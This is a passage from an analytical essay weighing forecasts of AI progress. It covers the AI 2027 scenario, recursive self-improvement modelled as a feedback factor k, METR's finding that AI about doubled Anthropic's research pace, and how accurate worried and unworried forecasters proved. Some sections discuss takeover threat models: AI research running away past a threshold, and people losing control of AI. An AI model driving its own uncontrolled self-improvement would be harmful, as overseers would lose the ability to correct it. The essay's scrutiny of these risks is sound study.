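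or until about May 2028. This was one of several methods, and he was struck that they gave similar answers. They are not fully independent, since he chose the inputs for each.

The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. Earlier forecasts had been vague about this. The change makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to score, because the authors could attribute a miss to any government or company that had slowed AI development.

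By November the project had moved its dates earlier again after a new report from METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and presented this as a disagreement with the project. He also thought many of these revisions were overdue, since the companies had been describing their internal progress for months.

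Other critics doubt that tests of AI measure much about real work. Malcolm Murray, an expert on risk management, told the Guardian that for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, AI would need many more practical skills, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. In November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam offered some evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which reported OpenAI's data on how long a task its AI could complete in the company's own research. The length of task it could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. Naam argued that tests favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, but he also called many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate".

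Four months of data from one company are not conclusive, and a broad slowdown would be hard to reconcile with the growth in revenue. But Naam is measuring the kind of work that matters most to AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's takeoff begins because its AIs can do the company's research. If real AIs still couldn't do that work, the forecast would be wrong even if test scores and revenue were high.

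## AI that speeds up AI research: a forecast still being tested

In *AI 2027*, takeoff begins when AI takes over AI research. Yudkowsky's 2008 account of FOOM depended on the same loop, recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965, writing that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky later popularized Good's term.

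The pessimists forecast that AI would speed up AI research in a feedback loop, and that this loop would run very fast, begin inside one project, and need little extra computing power. Some of these four claims could turn out right while others fail. By late 2026 there was evidence on all four, though much of it came from companies that sell AI.

### When gains produce further gains

Suppose researchers improve an AI by one unit, and the better AI then helps produce $k$ further units. Those units lead to $k^2$ more, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

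$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ the original unit grows into 2, and with $k = 0.9$ it grows into 10. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| $k$ | After one round | After three rounds | After ten rounds | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | No limit |

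The same sum applies to speed. If people and new hardware supply improvements at a steady rate, a loop with $k = 0.5$ eventually doubles the pace of progress but doesn't raise it further. A loop just below the threshold and one just above it look almost the same after one round.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor concerns the same threshold, and he had already made it in his 2008 paper on global risk. His figures there were 0.9994, which gives a total of about 1,700, and 1.0006, which gives a total without limit. He also warned that the speed of AI research is as poor a guide to the speed of a finished AI as the speed of physics research is to the speed of a nuclear reaction. He repeated the reactor comparison in the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

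In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He was framing a research question, so the paper contains few predictions to score.

Treating $k$ as fixed is a simplification, because it falls as researchers use up the easy improvements and rises as AI gets better at finding new ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these two effects using a single "reproduction number", with a threshold at 1. According to its model, AI can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if AI hasn't crossed it.

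### AI is already helping, under supervision

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The 26% is also a share of the work rather than a measure of how much faster the research went. If Claude had done its share instantly and everyone else had worked at their old pace, the research would have taken 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast.

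OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. But use was rising quickly. Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

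AI had done less well on a public test earlier in the year. Volunteers had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps, and METR asked six AI models to speed it up further. Each could spend up to $10,000, but The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions. Further gains were already hard to find, since people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and most of that work went into ideas that failed.

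*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may clear them quickly and then have little to do until somebody builds a taller robot. Similarly, an AI agent could make a burst of improvements and then find few more until somebody builds a more capable agent.

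The loop therefore exists, but people are still part of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) notes that no AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. This part of Yudkowsky's forecast looks much better than it did in 2008, when AI did almost no AI research. He deserves only modest credit, because Good had the idea decades earlier and Hanson also expected people to use tools to build better tools.

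### A pace that may have doubled

In September Anthropic said that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its development speed. Two months later METR, an outside group, came close to the opposite conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the assessment on eleven weeks of access to company data, including test scores for unreleased models, and on about 15 staff interviews.

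The estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores, including new unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analyzing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
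| Test scores that include other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Even if every employee were twelve times as productive, experiments would still take time and computing power.

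METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to faster progress, may be one of those causes. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

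In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the main finding significant but questioned how well it applies to more complex work, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

More seriously, readers can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

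The assessment still deserves more weight than a company's own claims, because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and it criticized Anthropic as well as confirming some of the company's statements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

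The finding also has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy says AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once development is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much and AI research by AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met it. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment. She may be right, but METR compared the new pace with an average over nineteen months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher.

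Some people who follow AI closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. *AI 2027* had forecast a 1.9-times speed-up in software progress, which looks about right or slightly low if METR is correct.

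METR published a newer assessment of publicly available models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Estimates of k

We can't tell from a doubled pace whether the loop can sustain itself, because a loop with $k = 0.5$ eventually doubles the pace and one with $k = 1$ doubles it after a single round, as the table of $k$ shows.

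Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. They multiplied three quantities:

$$k = \frac{\text{change in algorithms}}{\text{change in research effort}} \times \frac{\text{change in research effort}}{\text{change in AI capability}} \times \frac{\text{change in AI capability}}{\text{change in algorithms}}.$$

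Each fraction measures a separate effect, so the numerators and denominators don't simply cancel. The first, for example, measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the supply of training compute stay fixed.

Using Epoch's Capabilities Index, they calculated that the loop would sustain itself if one extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents was 9%. They therefore judged the loops "not currently strong enough", though they thought the effect had been growing. These figures imply

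$$k \approx \frac{9}{15} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5,$$

so the loop would eventually make progress two and a half times as fast, without running away.

The estimate is very uncertain. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In a September 2026 post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued that the loop was much weaker and would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same kind of strength, his $k$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop could make progress at most 25% faster. He added that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

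The table converts METR's later figures into rough values of $k$ for comparison, assuming that AI caused 80% of each speed-up. It gives one value for a loop that has already had its full effect and another for a loop that has completed only one round.

| Total speed-up | Part due to AI | $k$ if the loop has had its full effect | $k$ after only one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 0.24 |
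| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 |

This calculation is crude because $k$ changes over time and AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. The middle row is close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues and well above Naam's. But the range METR considered plausible runs from roughly Naam's upper value to values at which the loop is already running away, so we can't yet tell from these data which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

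Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the work until the other parts limit further progress. If training a model needs two processes that each use half the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves the total just above 50. Some processes can also become only so efficient. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

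METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

### One project, and how much computing power

Yudkowsky expected the loop to begin in one place, and that looks less likely than it did in 2008. OpenAI has its own research agents, and in *2027*, a personal blog, therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The leading companies seem to be entering the loop within months of each other, which fits the close race described earlier. There is some doubt about this because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.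 Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or it may partly have been catching up with them.

Secrecy could still keep more of the gains from AI research inside the company that makes them, and a small lead could then grow quickly. Anthropic withheld the details because they could help others go faster, and three models it finished training between July and October were still unreleased when METR reported. So far, though, the companies have copied each other's main advances within months.

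The claim about computing power has been the least accurate. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could improve itself in a basement by rewriting its own code. Today, using AI agents to improve AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, both to run the agents and to test their ideas. At $600 a day, an OpenAI researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in a working year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while experiments and other training used the rest. They also cite estimates that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

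Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing power needed to match older models. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model as good as GPT-2 took 700 times less in 2026 than in 2019. Yudkowsky had this kind of saving in mind. But researchers found those algorithms while using more and more hardware, and nobody knows how many they would have found without it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing, so its finding doesn't settle this. A real test would be whether a company's progress kept accelerating after it stopped adding hardware.

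### The gradualist and pessimist readings

A gradualist can fit all of this into Christiano's picture easily enough. He expected AI to add to what human researchers contribute, and its contribution to grow from a rate people could measure in advance. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. The work is also costly and spread over several companies. In 2026 a doubling of pace took about a year to appear, while under Yudkowsky's definition of FOOM the whole takeoff could take weeks or hours.

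Naam's newer evidence suggests that the loop is even slower. In the post on misleading charts, he used data from Google as well as OpenAI to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real work are far shorter than forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies. They also concern different kinds of work. AI could be improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but much more slowly on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model, in which "narrow" abilities useful for AI research accelerate but the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy do not.

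Pessimists answer that AI has not reached the threshold yet and that, like a reactor, it would look safe even just below it. Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thought full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that unexpected bottlenecks could appear. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that development could speed up further by default.

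The evidence so far seems to fit the gradualist account of the loop's start better than Yudkowsky's, because observers detected an acceleration while people still did most of the research. Yudkowsky's account allows for that but gives little reason to expect it. This early acceleration is much weaker evidence about what happens later. Both accounts allow $k$ to pass 1, and they differ more on how quickly the loop would go from doubling the pace of research to multiplying it by ten or a hundred, and on whether other companies would have time to follow.

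## Do people who worry more about AI predict it better?

Most of the record so far comes from a handful of people, and a single bold prediction, right or wrong, can change how accurate any of them looks. Tournaments and surveys collect probabilities from hundreds of people on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. We can use them to test whether people who worry more about AI also predict it better, at least a few years ahead.

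People who worry about AI often expect advanced AI soon, but these are separate beliefs, and researchers who sort forecasters by one learn little about the other.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century, and FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run.

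By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, and the difference between the groups in bits. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
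| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.5 bits |

The more worried group did better on all four, though the results surprised both groups. On the olympiad, the experts' figure was close to Christiano's 8%, while Yudkowsky's was 16%.

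Most of these results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the four questions were not independent. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is about 1.5 bits, or odds of a little under three to one in their favor. If the questions had been independent, the advantage would be six bits, or 64 to one.

Across all 38 resolved questions, experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on the four AI questions adds little to their overall average. If we treat those four results as yes-or-no events, the experts' Brier scores were better by a total of 0.94, or 0.025 per question when averaged over all 38. Small losses on the other questions could easily cancel that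 advantage.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

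In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results, whether or not the experts were worried.

They may also have known more about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* summarizes a contest from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and superforecasters both initially underestimated AI progress. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate it. Todd found a similar order in forecasts made over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated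 it. In these comparisons, people closer to the technology seem to have predicted more accurately, but none of the comparisons separates the effect of that closeness from the effect of worry.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the tournament is not good evidence that worried people are better or worse forecasters in general.

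A real connection could still have gone unnoticed. In a group of 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck in the accuracy scores also makes any true correlation look smaller:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. Suppose the true correlation was 0.3 and only a quarter of the variation came from skill. FRI would then have expected to observe 0.15, right on the edge of significance. I have no estimate of the real reliability, but with 38 questions, several of them closely related, it could well be low.

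The correlations also combine accuracy on every subject, so a participant who predicted AI well but hydrogen badly would look average. A better test would compare worried and unworried AI experts on the AI questions alone, but FRI's summary doesn't include that comparison.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Much of the tournament therefore rewarded people for expecting little to change, which is a poor test of whether they could foresee something unprecedented.

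Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. To explain the disagreement, they suggest that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe, and do so more freely when the outcome won't embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how much long-term risk from AI other people saw.

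The first of these findings is weaker support than it seems, because Yudkowsky's view is also consistent with ordinary forecasts for the near term and extreme ones for later. Misjudging what other people believe is harder to excuse, because no theory of AI requires it.

The participants as a whole also agreed much more about near-term AI than about its risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, whereas the average probabilities in the tournament's AI table differ by a factor of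 2.5. Disagreement about the pace of progress seems too small to explain most of the disagreement about risk.

### A worried crowd's forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

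| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
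| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These mostly worried forecasters did not overestimate AI progress overall. Two of their five median forecasts for test scores were almost exactly right, two were too low and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Flaws in the test may partly explain that miss. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that flawed test cases rejected correct solutions to at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited, and those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set.

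The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been closer. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, as *AI 2027* did.

They also underestimated one of the dangers. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training.

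Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time for the five tests, close to the ideal 80%, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Garfinkel's complaint about Yudkowsky's overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to apply to this group's forecasts of test scores, though fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges.

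Epoch AI compared respondents by their timelines. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the rest, but they were not more accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the test questions, while people with later dates averaged +0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

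A forecaster can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, while Lifland expects it much sooner. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views of how much test scores reflect progress toward AI that can do everything people can, which forecasts of test scores can't settle.

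The review did not compare accuracy by worry. Such a comparison would also have been difficult, because so few of the respondents were unworried.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra came third in the survey. Grading her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath. She had underestimated combined revenue, expecting about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. Her biological anchors estimate also now looks too late.

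In January 2026 she made new forecasts for five kinds of task. For each kind, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked all ten forecasts in mid-August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Kind of task | Easier task | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
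| Organizing events | Run a child's birthday party: unclear | Run a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not done |
| Designing games | Make a poor but playable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent original text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

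AI progress was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics. Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the July 2026 olympiad, a year after the best systems failed on problem 6. AI agents had also resolved more than a dozen open math questions, though people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write a publishable paper on their own.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but that figure depends on whether the doubtful cases count as successes. Her probabilities imply that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes came at an even pace from mid-January. AI had managed four if we count the two "probably" and "arguably" cases, which is a third more than expected, but only two were clearly done, a third fewer. Assuming an even pace slightly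 overstates how many successes she should have expected by mid-August, because AI keeps improving and more of them should come late in the year. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

Her revenue forecast may be too low again. She expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a rate of $110 billion a year in December 2026, but press reports in August already put OpenAI and Anthropic at about $105 billion.

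In the same January post, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of AI. She complained that some people expect "doomers" to predict imminent death, and said that most likely nothing too crazy would happen in 2026. If nobody loses control of AI in 2026, someone who had called it impossible will outscore her by

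$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.007 \text{ bits}.$$

Another uneventful year is therefore almost no evidence against a worried forecaster who gives probabilities like hers.

### Dates that no one can score yet

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The superforecasters' was 2047, although in 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts.

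These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines that could do every task, apparently including physical work, by 2030, a more demanding achievement about twenty years sooner.

The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts will gain about 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has, and lose only about 0.12 if he hasn't. FRI plans to check whether the people who were most accurate over five to eight years have different views about long-run risk.
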